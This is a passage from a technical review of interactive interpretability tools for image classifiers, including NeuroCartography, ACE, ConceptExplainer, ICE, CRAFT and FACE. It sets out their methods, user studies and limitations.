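These groups stay within one layer. To relate neurons across layers, NeuroCartography also gives each neuron a vector, called its embedding, and trains the vectors so that neurons with the same top images end up close together. For each image, it lists the neurons that have the image among their top 200, shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next one. A list of 50 neurons produces 49 pairs instead of the 1,225 possible ones. For every pair (i, j), it also draws ten random neurons m to serve as examples of unrelated neurons. Training minimises

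J = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ [ −log σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ) − Σₘ ( log(1 − σ(Vᵢ · Vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(Vⱼ · Vₘ)) ) ],

where Vᵢ is the vector of neuron i and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose two vectors have a dot product of 2. If the neurons are a sampled pair, they add only 0.13 to the loss, but if one of them is a random neuron, they add 2.13. Training therefore pulls the vectors of paired neurons together and pushes random ones apart. UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions for display.

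Two neurons are close on this map if they tend to respond to the same photographs. "Dog face" lies near "furry body" because dogs have both. A hand detector could similarly lie near a fish-scale detector if both responded to photographs of people holding fish. The map doesn't show whether one neuron influences the other, or whether either affects a prediction.

A few neurons that responded to watermarks lay far from all the others on the map. Park and colleagues explain that a watermark can appear on a picture of almost anything, so these neurons are often active together but not with neurons for any particular content. Four of them also shared a group in one of the last layers. Nobody had supplied a "watermark" label, so the example shows that such a map can help people find concepts they did not list in advance.

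Park and colleagues use "isolated" to describe only the watermark concept's position on the map. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested how watermarks affect class scores in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 pictures and checked how well each class score distinguished the marked pictures from the originals. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Across the networks, the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", as well as "carton", where PCX later found the same flaw.

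Bykov and colleagues also removed units from a network called DenseNet-161, leaving out the 0.5% in its last hidden layer that were most sensitive to Chinese watermarks. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining units, using a different set of photographs. The new classifier depended much less on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% of the units had no significant effect on its accuracy. The experiment shows how removing a set of neurons can test a claim about what they do, although it did not use NeuroCartography's groups.

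### From groups to predictions

NeuroCartography links its groups to classes in a graph much like Summit's. A user who selects "Maltese dog" sees circles for groups of neurons, arranged by layer, with thicker lines for stronger connections. Hovering over a circle shows image patches that strongly activate its neurons.

NeuroCartography measures a neuron's importance to a class by counting the class's images for which the neuron is among the five most active in its layer. A group's importance is the average importance of its ten most important neurons, or of all its neurons if it has fewer than ten. To measure the connection between two groups in different layers, NeuroCartography counts the images in which a neuron in the earlier layer strongly activates one in the later layer, and averages these counts over all pairs of neurons from the two groups.

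These numbers measure activity on the way to a prediction, not its effect on the class score, so they are not comparable to the TCAV scores that ConceptExplainer, a later interactive tool, attaches to its concepts. Park and colleagues did not test whether removing a highly ranked group lowers the class score more than removing a low-ranked one. They suggested removing neurons and tracking accuracy as future work, but mainly to check whether neurons in a group are redundant.

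Redundancy also makes the effect of removing a single neuron hard to interpret. If five neurons respond to dog faces, removing one may change little because the other four remain. Removing the whole group would be a fairer test of the concept's importance, and NeuroCartography's groups could have made that test easy to set up.

NeuroCartography does include one kind of intervention, the **concept cascade**. When a user clicks on a group of neurons, the tool sets every value in their activation maps to 1. It then runs the later layers without an input image and shows which groups become active. A cascade from a "dog face" group in a middle layer activated a "furry dog face" group in a later layer and neurons linked to other breeds, such as beagles. A cascade from a neuron that responds to curves activated more curve detectors in later layers, similar to those that other researchers had identified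 by hand.

A cascade shows what the network's weights make possible, but it starts from activations unlike those of any photograph. A real dog face activates neurons in one part of the image, not equally everywhere, and it also activates many other neurons, which can completely change the result. Suppose a later neuron computes "dog face" minus 2 × "fur" and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 1 in a cascade that activates only "dog face", but 0 for a photograph where both features have an activation of 1, because the result is −1. A neuron that computes "dog face" plus "fur" minus 1.5, with negative results again set to 0, would output 0 in the cascade and 0.5 for the photograph.

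Park and colleagues did not report whether the chains they found also occur on real images. One way to check would be to reduce a group's activations while the network processes photographs of dogs, and see whether the later groups that the cascade reached become less active.

### What crowd workers recognised

The main evaluation tested whether people could see what the neurons in a group had in common. Park and colleagues recruited 244 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 3,374 judgements. Each task showed image patches for six neurons. In most tasks, five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. NeuroCartography had formed half of these groups, and the researchers had picked the other half by hand. In about one task in seven, all six neurons were chosen at random.

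Participants knew that a set could be entirely random or contain three to five related neurons. They selected any neurons they thought belonged together and described what those neurons had in common. Because they could select as many as they liked, they could err by including an unrelated neuron or by leaving out a related one.

| Neurons shown | Unrelated neurons wrongly included | Area under the curve | Similarity of descriptions |
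|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked groups | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography groups | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | 30.6% (random sets) | 0.50 (chance) | 0.30 (different sets) |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen group member was selected by a larger share of participants than a randomly chosen outsider. Park and colleagues compared descriptions using a language model that turns each one into a vector, so that "dots" and "circles" count as similar. The baseline of 0.30 is the average similarity between descriptions of different sets.

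People therefore recognised the automatic groups almost as well as the hand-picked ones, and described them fairly consistently. The 30.6% for random sets shows how readily people see a pattern where none exists. Any study that only asks whether a group "makes sense" would count such answers as successes.

The task may have been easier than it looks. The outsider could come from any layer, so a patch of plain texture might appear next to five dog faces. Neurons in the same group also tend to share top images, so some of their patches may have come from the same photographs. A harder test would have used an outsider from the same layer that responded to some of the same photographs, to see whether people could tell a group for dog faces from a neuron for dogs' bodies.

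As in the ProtoFac study, participants saw patches and not the network's output, so even a perfect score would say nothing about predictions.

### Neurons with several meanings

Park and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to label each group by hand and that the method can't split a polysemantic neuron between groups. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars would ideally belong partly to a cat group and partly to a car group. Later researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to separate such meanings, replacing neurons with new directions.

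*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the neurons but clusters the image patches that most strongly activate each one, so one neuron might have a set of cat patches and a set of car patches. Each set gets its own connections to neurons in the previous layer.

NeurFlow also defines importance by removal, so a neuron's important inputs are the neurons in the previous layer whose removal most changes its list of top patches. If only 10 of a neuron's original top 50 patches remain after a removal, the removed neurons largely determined what it responds to. Testing every possible set would take too long, so Cao and colleagues rank neurons with integrated gradients, a method that multiplies a neuron's activation by its average effect as the activation rises from zero to its real value. They report that this ranking correlates strongly with the effect of removing neurons. Removal tests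 influence more directly than counting which neurons are active together, although it may change another neuron's list of patches without changing a prediction.

### Comparing networks

Maps of different networks are hard to compare. Carter and colleagues had found that atlases of even slightly different models have little useful in common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, found the same problem with NeuroCartography. When they applied it to one network at several points in training, the neurons for cars flipped, rotated and shifted across the map.

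ConceptEvo places the neurons of different networks in one vector space, using images to link them. It first learns vectors for the neurons of one fully trained network, much as NeuroCartography does. It then finds a vector for each image, so that the average vector of the ten images that activate a neuron most is close to that neuron's own vector. A neuron from any other network gets the average vector of its own top images. If "wheel" neurons in two networks respond to the same photographs, they end up in the same position.

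In a study with 260 people and the same kind of task as before, the area under the curve was 0.90 for groups from the starting network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and stages of training. ConceptEvo also showed what went wrong when the network VGG16 learned with steps that were too large. Its neurons had begun to lose their variety before its accuracy reached zero, and in the end almost all neurons in the last convolutional layer responded mainly to backgrounds.

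ConceptEvo includes a kind of test that NeuroCartography lacked. It scores each neuron by whether the change in its activations between two stages of training raises a class score. Like TCAV, it multiplies this change by the gradient and calculates the share of the class's images with a positive result. In one network, a neuron that had switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands scored 0.92 for "bow tie". Over 70% of the training pictures of bow ties show someone wearing one.

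To check the scores, Park, Lee and colleagues divided the neurons in each layer into quarters by importance and returned one quarter at a time to its earlier activations. They did this in three networks for 100 classes. Reverting the most important quarter reduced accuracy the most, while reverting the least important sometimes increased it. Reverting a random quarter had an effect between the two. The scores therefore reflect, at least roughly, what the network uses. But the test concerns changes in single neurons during training, so it does not show that the groups people recognise work as units.

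Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) instead use words to compare networks in *CAN*, short for concept-aligned neurons. They point out that methods like NeuroCartography can show that neurons are related without making clear why. Their tool uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to score how well each word fits each image. It then links a neuron to the words whose scores rise and fall with the neuron's activations. The words form a hierarchy, so a user can compare two networks on a concept as broad as "animal" or as specific as "sled dog".

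One comparison used a network trained on 550 classes of artificial objects and another trained on 450 classes of natural ones. Both had neurons for underwater scenes, but the tool linked those in the first network to "snorkel" and "oxygen mask" and those in the second to "anemone fish" and "sea slug". These links fit the training data and show a difference between the networks that accuracy alone would not reveal.

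Automatic naming removes the need for handwritten labels but introduces its own errors. CAN linked some neurons that respond to dogs with the names Tyson, Leo and Bailey, which Li, Jeong and colleagues suspect came from captions of pet photographs in CLIP's training data. They evaluated the tool through case studies and interviews with three people, who all found the interface intuitive.

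## Interactive explorers of automatically found concepts, 2019 to 2022

TCAV can score a concept's influence on a class, but only after someone has thought of the concept and collected pictures of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated both steps with ACE, a method that finds groups of similar image fragments and gives each group a TCAV score. ACE produces long lists of concepts, some of them meaningless, so other researchers built interactive tools for correcting and exploring the lists.

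### Concepts from image fragments

ACE explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments tend to show objects or parts, and small ones show textures or colours.
2. Resize each segment to fit the network's input, fill the empty area with grey and record the activations at one layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by their activations and keep the 40 nearest to each cluster's centre.
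4. Discard clusters that are too small or come from too few images, such as patches of grass that all appear in one photograph.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a concept and calculate its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier Inception-V3. Some results were unsurprising. For police vans, the word "police" mattered and the asphalt under the van did not. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them.

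Thirty people then took part in tests of whether the clusters made sense. In one, they correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In another, they compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

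Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network uses these concepts by adding and removing them in 1,000 new images. Adding the five highest-scoring concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Because five concepts can cover much of an object, these results are weaker evidence about any single concept.

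The researchers also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of these jumbled pictures in 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The network can therefore recognise some classes from fragments, without the shape of the whole object.

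Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, although none was among the five most important for any class. It also returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts. They could not tell whether the network treats these differently or the clustering had split one concept into three. Like ProtoFac, ACE feeds image fragments surrounded by blank space to a network that was trained on whole photographs.

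### Correcting concepts by hand

Segments with similar activations may not look alike to a person. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, therefore let the user decide what belongs to a concept. Their tool, ConceptExtract, is for people who develop networks.

ConceptExtract arranges image segments on a grid, with similar ones close together, and can mark those from images that the network misclassified. A user who notices a pattern picks four or five segments that show it and as many that don't. The tool trains a small classifier on the activations of these segments, which then scores the remaining segments from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (concept present). The user corrects some of the classifier's mistakes and retrains it. Each round takes about 50 seconds.

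This is a form of active learning, in which a person labels the examples that should help a classifier most. Standard versions select the examples the classifier is least sure of. ConceptExtract instead encourages users to correct mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. In tests on road scenes with labelled objects, this approach found the right segments more accurately than the standard one.

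Some concepts were still hard to extract. With activations from a network that divides road scenes into road, obstacles and background, about 40% of the 50 top-scoring segments for "toy car" and about 50% of those for "dog" were correct. With activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, about 70% and 90% were correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the road network never had to distinguish one kind of obstacle from another. If so, a failed extraction can show that the network barely represents a concept, even one the user has defined clearly.

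In one case study, Zhao and colleagues examined ten ImageNet classes that the classifier ResNet-101 often got wrong. "Human face" had a high TCAV score for the fish "tench", which supports what Hohman and colleagues concluded from Summit. Because the two studies used different networks, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the link between faces and tench comes from the training photographs. "Stripes" scored high for tigers, tiger cats and tabby cats, which the network often confused.

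They also compared ResNet-101 with DenseNet, which did better on images with faces and worse on images with sky. Averaging the two networks' predictions gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 80.5% and 80.0% for the networks separately. But averaging often helps even when nobody has studied the networks' concepts, so this gain does little to confirm the analysis.

In a second case study, Zhao and colleagues noticed that the road network sometimes missed obstacles in the shade of trees. They built a "shadow" concept, confirmed that the network did worse on images containing it, and added artificial shadows to the training images. The overlap between predicted and labelled areas rose from 50.6% to 53.1% for obstacles and from 75.8% to 83.6% for the road. In a second network, the overlap rose from 57.4% to 58.6% for obstacles and did not change for the road.

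Here a visual tool led to a specific hypothesis, a change in training and a measured improvement. But the scores cover all test images, so they don't show whether the gains came from shaded obstacles. A comparison with another alteration, such as random changes in brightness, would have shown whether shadows in particular mattered.

### ConceptExplainer

ConceptExtract depends on a developer who can spot likely faults. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool designed for people with no expertise in deep learning. It finds concepts with ACE and lets users explore them for the whole network, a class or a single image.

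Users can change the settings, but by default the tool takes 50 images per class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, as ACE does. It records activations at mixed4c, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, and forms ten clusters per class. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, earlier layers are better for grouping textures and colours, and later ones for grouping objects, so using a middle layer may favour concepts such as stripes.

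For each cluster, ConceptExplainer trains 20 concept vectors, averages their TCAV scores and uses a t-test to remove concepts with no consistent influence. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 vectors, so ConceptExplainer's scores are less stable.

The tool extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Many were near duplicates, such as snowy backgrounds behind huskies and behind wolves. ConceptExplainer therefore clusters the concepts again, this time across classes. It treats concepts in the same cluster as similar and all others as unrelated, so the overlap a user sees between classes depends partly on the number of clusters.

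Huang and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a hypothetical user who starts with the whole network. One panel groups similar classes and colours each group by accuracy. Another shows every concept as a hexagonal tile, with borders around the clusters. The user opens a cluster with high TCAV scores and finds that its two most influential concepts, one from "zebra" and one from "lionfish", both look like stripes.

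At the class level, each class has a card that shows its concepts as dots, arranged from negative to positive influence. Lines connect concepts in the same cluster, and several run between the zebra and lionfish cards. A list below shows example segments for each concept. The three most influential zebra concepts are all stripes, while desert, grassland and unclear patches rank lower.

For single images, the tool displays a grid with a row for each concept and a column for each photograph. Each cell's colour shows whether the concept raises or lowers that photograph's class score. In one example, the user opens a picture of zebras that the network labelled "llama". The animals are tiny, and grass and sky fill most of the picture. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network found no stripes and relied on the background. This is plausible, and they could have tested it easily by cropping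 the photograph around the zebras.

The user then looks at "tiger cat", a class with low accuracy. A table of errors lists 11 photographs labelled "tiger cat" that the network classified as tigers. All 11 appear to show tigers, so the labels were wrong. Dreyer and colleagues later found the same fault using PCX. Most of the tiger-cat concepts had a negative influence, and many were incomprehensible. The one with the most negative influence showed tiger stripes.

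Huang and colleagues suggest that the stripes had no positive influence because the tigers in the mislabelled photographs were small. A simpler explanation is that a network that can tell tigers from tiger cats should treat tiger stripes as evidence against "tiger cat". ACE found the stripes among the tiger-cat images only because some of those images showed tigers.

### Ten people and three tasks

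To evaluate ConceptExplainer, Huang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students in computer science and one data analyst. None had expertise in deep learning or had heard of concept-based explanations. After some training, they completed three tasks while thinking aloud:

- For one class with high accuracy and one with low accuracy, they said which concepts they could understand and whether the influence of each made sense.
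- For two classes that the network often confused, such as "police van" and "ambulance", they identified shared and distinctive concepts.
- For seven kinds of vehicle, they described what the network had and had not learned about vehicles in general.

They then explored freely for at least ten minutes and rated the tool on seven-point scales. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average. Nine of the ten participants gave one of the top two ratings for how easy the tool was to understand, nine for how easy it was to learn and six for how easy it was to use.

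A couple of participants noticed the mislabelled tigers without prompting. Anyone could verify this error, but participants could have found it from the photographs and their labels alone.

Participants sometimes got stuck on concepts with no visible theme, and Huang and colleagues saw no easy solution, because automatic discovery always produces some noise. Four people had trouble linking concepts to the matching parts of an image. Three found some results for single images counterintuitive, and the tool could not explain them. One asked why tiger cats with strongly positive concepts were still misclassified, another why the word "police" had a negative influence on a police van, and a third why taxis with only negative influences were classified correctly.

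### Positive influence, wrong prediction

The participants appear to have read a concept's influence as its share of the evidence for a class. This would be a contribution, the part of the current class score that is due to the concept, compared with a baseline such as the concept's absence. TCAV instead measures sensitivity, or how fast the class score changes with a small step towards the concept.

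*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference between contribution and sensitivity with the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are 0, the output is 1, and X₂ contributes all of it, since sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. But the output is sensitive only to X₁, because a small change in X₁ would alter it at a rate of 1, while a small change in X₂ would barely alter it. The two quantities also have different units, since a contribution is an amount of output and a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input.

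The output can lose all sensitivity to a feature because the feature has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the sensitivity is zero, although the input alone makes the output 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that the two kinds of measure serve different purposes, which coincide only in linear models.

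The table uses invented class scores to show how each of the participants' puzzles could arise. Here a is the strength of the concept in the image, and the contribution is the score minus the score at a = 0.

| Concept and class | Class score | a | Sensitivity | Contribution | Present score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, "tiger cat" | 2a + 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 | 3 |
| Grass, "taxi" | 5 − 2a | 0 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
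| "Police" lettering, "police van" | 4a − a² | 3 | −2 | +3 | 3 |

In the first row, stripes help "tiger cat", but if the "tiger" score is 4a, it equals 4 and "tiger" wins. Adding more stripes would increase the lead of "tiger". In the second, grass would count against "taxi", but the picture contains none. In the third, a little more lettering would lower the score, but removing all of it would also lower the score, from 3 to 0.

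Huang and colleagues did not find out which explanation applied to which image. A concept vector that represents its segments poorly could also produce the same puzzles. In one of their own examples, they made a mistake similar to the participants'. They attributed the network's mistaking a police van for an ambulance to the slightly higher influence scores of the ambulance concepts. These scores describe the effect of a small change, so they can't explain why one class scores higher than the other. A tool could address that question by showing how much the gap between the two class scores changes when each concept is removed.

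### Judging a tool by its insights

A study like this, without a comparison or known right answers, can show that people can use a tool, like it and form opinions about the network with it. It can also reveal confusion, as the questions about misclassified images did. It can't show that the opinions are correct, or that people would have done worse with a page of photographs and predictions.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) included both a comparison and known correct answers. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Leg position distinguished the animals, but colour and block shape also gave clues. By changing one property at a time, the researchers confirmed that their network responded consistently to these three properties and not to background colour or posture.

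They assigned each of 240 people to one of three kinds of explanation: a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output, highlighted regions for concepts from a factorised layer, or counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the prediction. Participants judged whether each property was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

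| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

People who saw concepts did worse than chance on every property. About 81% said the background was relevant when it was not, while only 32% said the animal's colour was relevant. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal.

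The result does not apply directly to ConceptExplainer, because the study's concepts came from a different method and Sixt and colleagues chose properties that overlap in the image. Methods that highlight regions cannot separate such properties. But colour, shape and texture also overlap in ordinary photographs. Sixt and colleagues also argue that tests like ACE's, in which people sort images into concepts, cannot measure what people have learned about the network.

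Such evidence is also scarce for other visual tools for machine learning. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on these tools, including those on Summit, NeuroCartography and ConceptExplainer. Most aimed to improve the way people build or use models, but only 19 described or measured the effect of an action someone took because of what the tool showed. Many also relied on a few experts and familiar datasets. ConceptExtract's shadow experiment, which was not in the sample, is the kind of evidence they were looking for.

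Visual analytics systems should arguably be judged by a different standard. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, collected criticisms from 24 researchers who had built such systems and asked 17 researchers how they would reply. One argument is that these systems are meant to produce insights during open-ended work, which a short task with a single right answer may not capture. Controlled comparisons are also hard to arrange because specialised tools often have no fair rival, there are no standard tasks, and the code for many systems is unavailable. Observing users at work can show how a tool fits into their jobs.

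Ten participants is a fairly large group for this field. Among 30 papers on visual systems from a 2021 conference, 22 included observations of users, with an average of 4.7 participants, and only three included controlled experiments comparing the system with another.

However, the researchers interviewed by Wu and colleagues criticized some common practices. Some said scenarios with invented users are not evaluation at all. Others warned that ratings from a few people mean little and that positive comments may be cherry-picked. Wu and colleagues also list doubtful insights as a common criticism. They consider controlled comparisons worth developing despite the difficulties. For instance, a system could be compared with an early prototype or a version that lacks one component.

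Insight is a reasonable goal for an explorer, but an insight about a network can be true or false. Looking at the photographs is enough to confirm that some tiger cats are mislabelled, but testing whether GoogLeNet recognises zebras by their stripes requires an intervention, such as painting out the stripes. A simple control for ConceptExplainer would have been to shuffle the influence scores for half the participants. If they found the shuffled scores as sensible as the other half found the real ones, participants' satisfaction would have had little to do with the network. This is a real possibility, since people in the NeuroCartography study often saw patterns in random sets of neurons.

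Some later work follows the same pattern, such as *ConceptViz* (2025), an explorer for language models whose evaluation also included usability ratings. *Model Literacy* (2026) proposes that evaluations should also measure how well users understand the method behind a display, and predicts that this matters more for less intuitive methods. The confusion between sensitivity and contribution suggests that TCAV is one of them.

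### Prototypes for deepfake forensics

Specialists can judge whether a tool meets the demands of their own work. *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023) is an explorer designed for forensic experts who have to decide whether a video is a deepfake (manipulated with AI) and defend that decision in court.

ProtoExplorer uses DPNet, a ProtoPNet-style prototype network with 20 prototypes for genuine videos and 20 for manipulated ones. Each prototype is a small area of a face from a training video, together with its motion over the next nine frames. An expert selects part of a disputed video and sees how much each prototype contributes to the "genuine" and "manipulated" scores over time.

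Experts can also delete a prototype or replace it with another fragment from the training videos. The tool then retrains the last layer, which takes a few seconds at most, and shows the effect on accuracy before the expert accepts the change. Because the prototypes are part of the network, these edits change how it makes predictions. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues contrast this with ProtoViewer, an earlier explorer based on ProtoFac, where the prototypes belong only to a surrogate model.

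Five experts from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, each with more than nine years of experience there, tried the first version of ProtoExplorer in sessions of 90 to 110 minutes. The researchers did not compare it with the experts' existing tools, because those used different training data and networks and didn't let users edit the model. The evaluation therefore can't establish whether ProtoExplorer makes experts more accurate, but the researchers did learn what experts need from an explanation.

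In court, the experts have to show that they examined the whole face, including the eyebrows, teeth and hairline, but the prototypes left some regions out. Several prototypes were also almost identical, and when one expert replaced the duplicates with three more varied ones, accuracy rose slightly. Sometimes the genuine prototypes covered one region, such as the nose, and the manipulated ones another, such as the chin, which made the two sets hard to compare. The network also matched prototypes to different parts of the face in the disputed video, possibly because the motion was similar. The experts found this motion hard to interpret.

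The network certainly used the prototypes in its predictions, so the experts' difficulty was in understanding them. After the first round, the researchers added a map of possible replacements and a display of the facial regions the prototypes covered. In follow-up interviews, the experts still found the map hard to understand and wanted to search for prototypes by features such as the mouth or eyelashes.

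## Factorisations tied to the model's predictions, 2021 to 2026

ACE, the source of ConceptExplainer's concepts, discards some image fragments and ignores how far the rest lie from their cluster's centre. As a result, users cannot turn its concepts back into activations to check whether the network would still make the same prediction. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) made this check possible by replacing the clustering with non-negative factorisation. The method, ICE, appeared at a conference in 2021. Later methods measured each concept's effect on the prediction or built that effect into the search for concepts.

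### One weight per concept

ICE usually works on the last activation maps, where only the class weights, v, and a constant, b, separate the averaged activations from the class score. It takes images of one class, makes a table A with a row for every image position, and splits it into

A = WH + R,

where H holds the patterns, W holds their strengths at each position, and R is whatever the concepts fail to rebuild. If w and r are the averages of W and R over one image's positions, the class score is

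score = wHv + rv + b.

The product Hv gives each concept a single weight in the class score, and that weight is the same for every image.

Suppose the patterns are (1, 1) and (0, 2) and the class weights are (2, −0.5). The two concepts then have weights of 1.5 and −1. If their average strengths in a photograph are 3 and 1, they contribute 4.5 and −1 to the score, and the rebuilt activations are (3, 5). If the real activations are (3.2, 5), the remainder adds 0.4, so the score is 3.9 when b is zero.

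Concept strengths can't be negative, so a concept with a positive weight never lowers the score. This would have prevented some of the confusion among ConceptExplainer's participants. At earlier layers the weights differ between images, and ICE can only average them.

Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) with clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). The surrogate built from PCA matched the original network best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. They also recruited 157 people online, showed them a picture with one concept highlighted, and asked which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

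| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, but NMF clearly beat PCA every time. PCA therefore preserved the predictions best but was the factorisation people understood least. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but were just as confident in their answers.

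Any surrogate's predictions will sometimes differ from those of the network it explains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could use the surrogate itself as the classifier where accurate explanations matter most. With 30 or more concepts, this would lower accuracy by 2–5%.

### Crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, also uses non-negative factorisation, but it starts from random crops of images. It resizes each crop to fill the network's input, which avoids the grey padding used in ACE and suits modern classifiers, many of which train on crops. It selects images by the network's prediction rather than their true label, so misclassified images are included. Each crop's averaged activations form one row of A.

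Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The objection looks mistaken, because ICE applies the same patterns at every position.

CRAFT's method for separating concepts that blend near the output is more useful. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In a test, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, and the others were right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time. Only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or with its broader concept, both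 groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

To rank concepts, CRAFT weakens them at random and watches the output. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the later part of the network, g:

Y = g((W ⊙ M)H),

where M holds the random numbers and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The **total Sobol index** of concept i is

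Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | every random number except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

CRAFT varies the strength of concept i while holding all the other concepts fixed, and measures the resulting variance in the output. It averages this variance over many settings of the other concepts, then divides by the output's total variance.

For the earlier photograph with wheel and sky activations of (3, 4), the "car" score is Y = 6m₁, so the wheel has an index of 1 and the sky an index of 0. If the score instead depended on the two concepts appearing together, as in Y = m₁m₂, each would have an index of 4/7, or 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect the two concepts share.

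A Sobol index has no sign, so a user needs another check to find out whether an important concept raises or lowers the class score. For example, a score of 6 − 6m₁ would also give the first concept an index of 1.

On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, and adding them back in Sobol order raised it faster. The same happened with other kinds of factorisation. This is partly expected, because a Sobol index already measures the effect of weakening a concept, while TCAV counts how often a tiny step towards the concept raises the class score.

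CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in an image. This requires calculating how a concept's weight would change if a pixel changed, but a solver computes the weights in many steps. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which calculates the change from the conditions that the final solution satisfies, without retracing the solver's steps. With a single pattern (1, 1), for example, the best weight for activations (a₁, a₂) is their average, so raising either activation by 1 raises the weight by 0.5. Ordinary backpropagation then links the activations to the pixels, and almost any heat-map method can draw the result.

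For the class "chain saw", the maps highlighted the engine and the blade, but also heads, jeans and tree trunks. In the prediction tests of Colin and colleagues, CRAFT helped people more than ACE or any heat-map method on huskies and leaves, but not on foxes.

### Penalising changed probabilities

ICE and CRAFT look for patterns that rebuild the activations and consider the prediction only afterwards. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that this is too late. Factorisation favours whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the classifier needs it, and the later part of the network can magnify a small error. (The bound that Kůr and colleagues proved still holds, but its constant may be too large to help.)

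ProtoFac had already added a term that rewards keeping the predicted class. FACE compares the probabilities of all the classes, and minimises

½‖A − WH‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ),

where p holds the original network's probabilities, q holds those from the rebuilt activations, and λ sets the importance of the second term. This term, the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network gives two classes 90% and 10% and the surrogate gives them 60% and 40%, both choose the same class and agreement is perfect, but the divergence is 0.23.

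Bhusal and colleagues tested the three methods on ten ImageNet classes with ResNet-34:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

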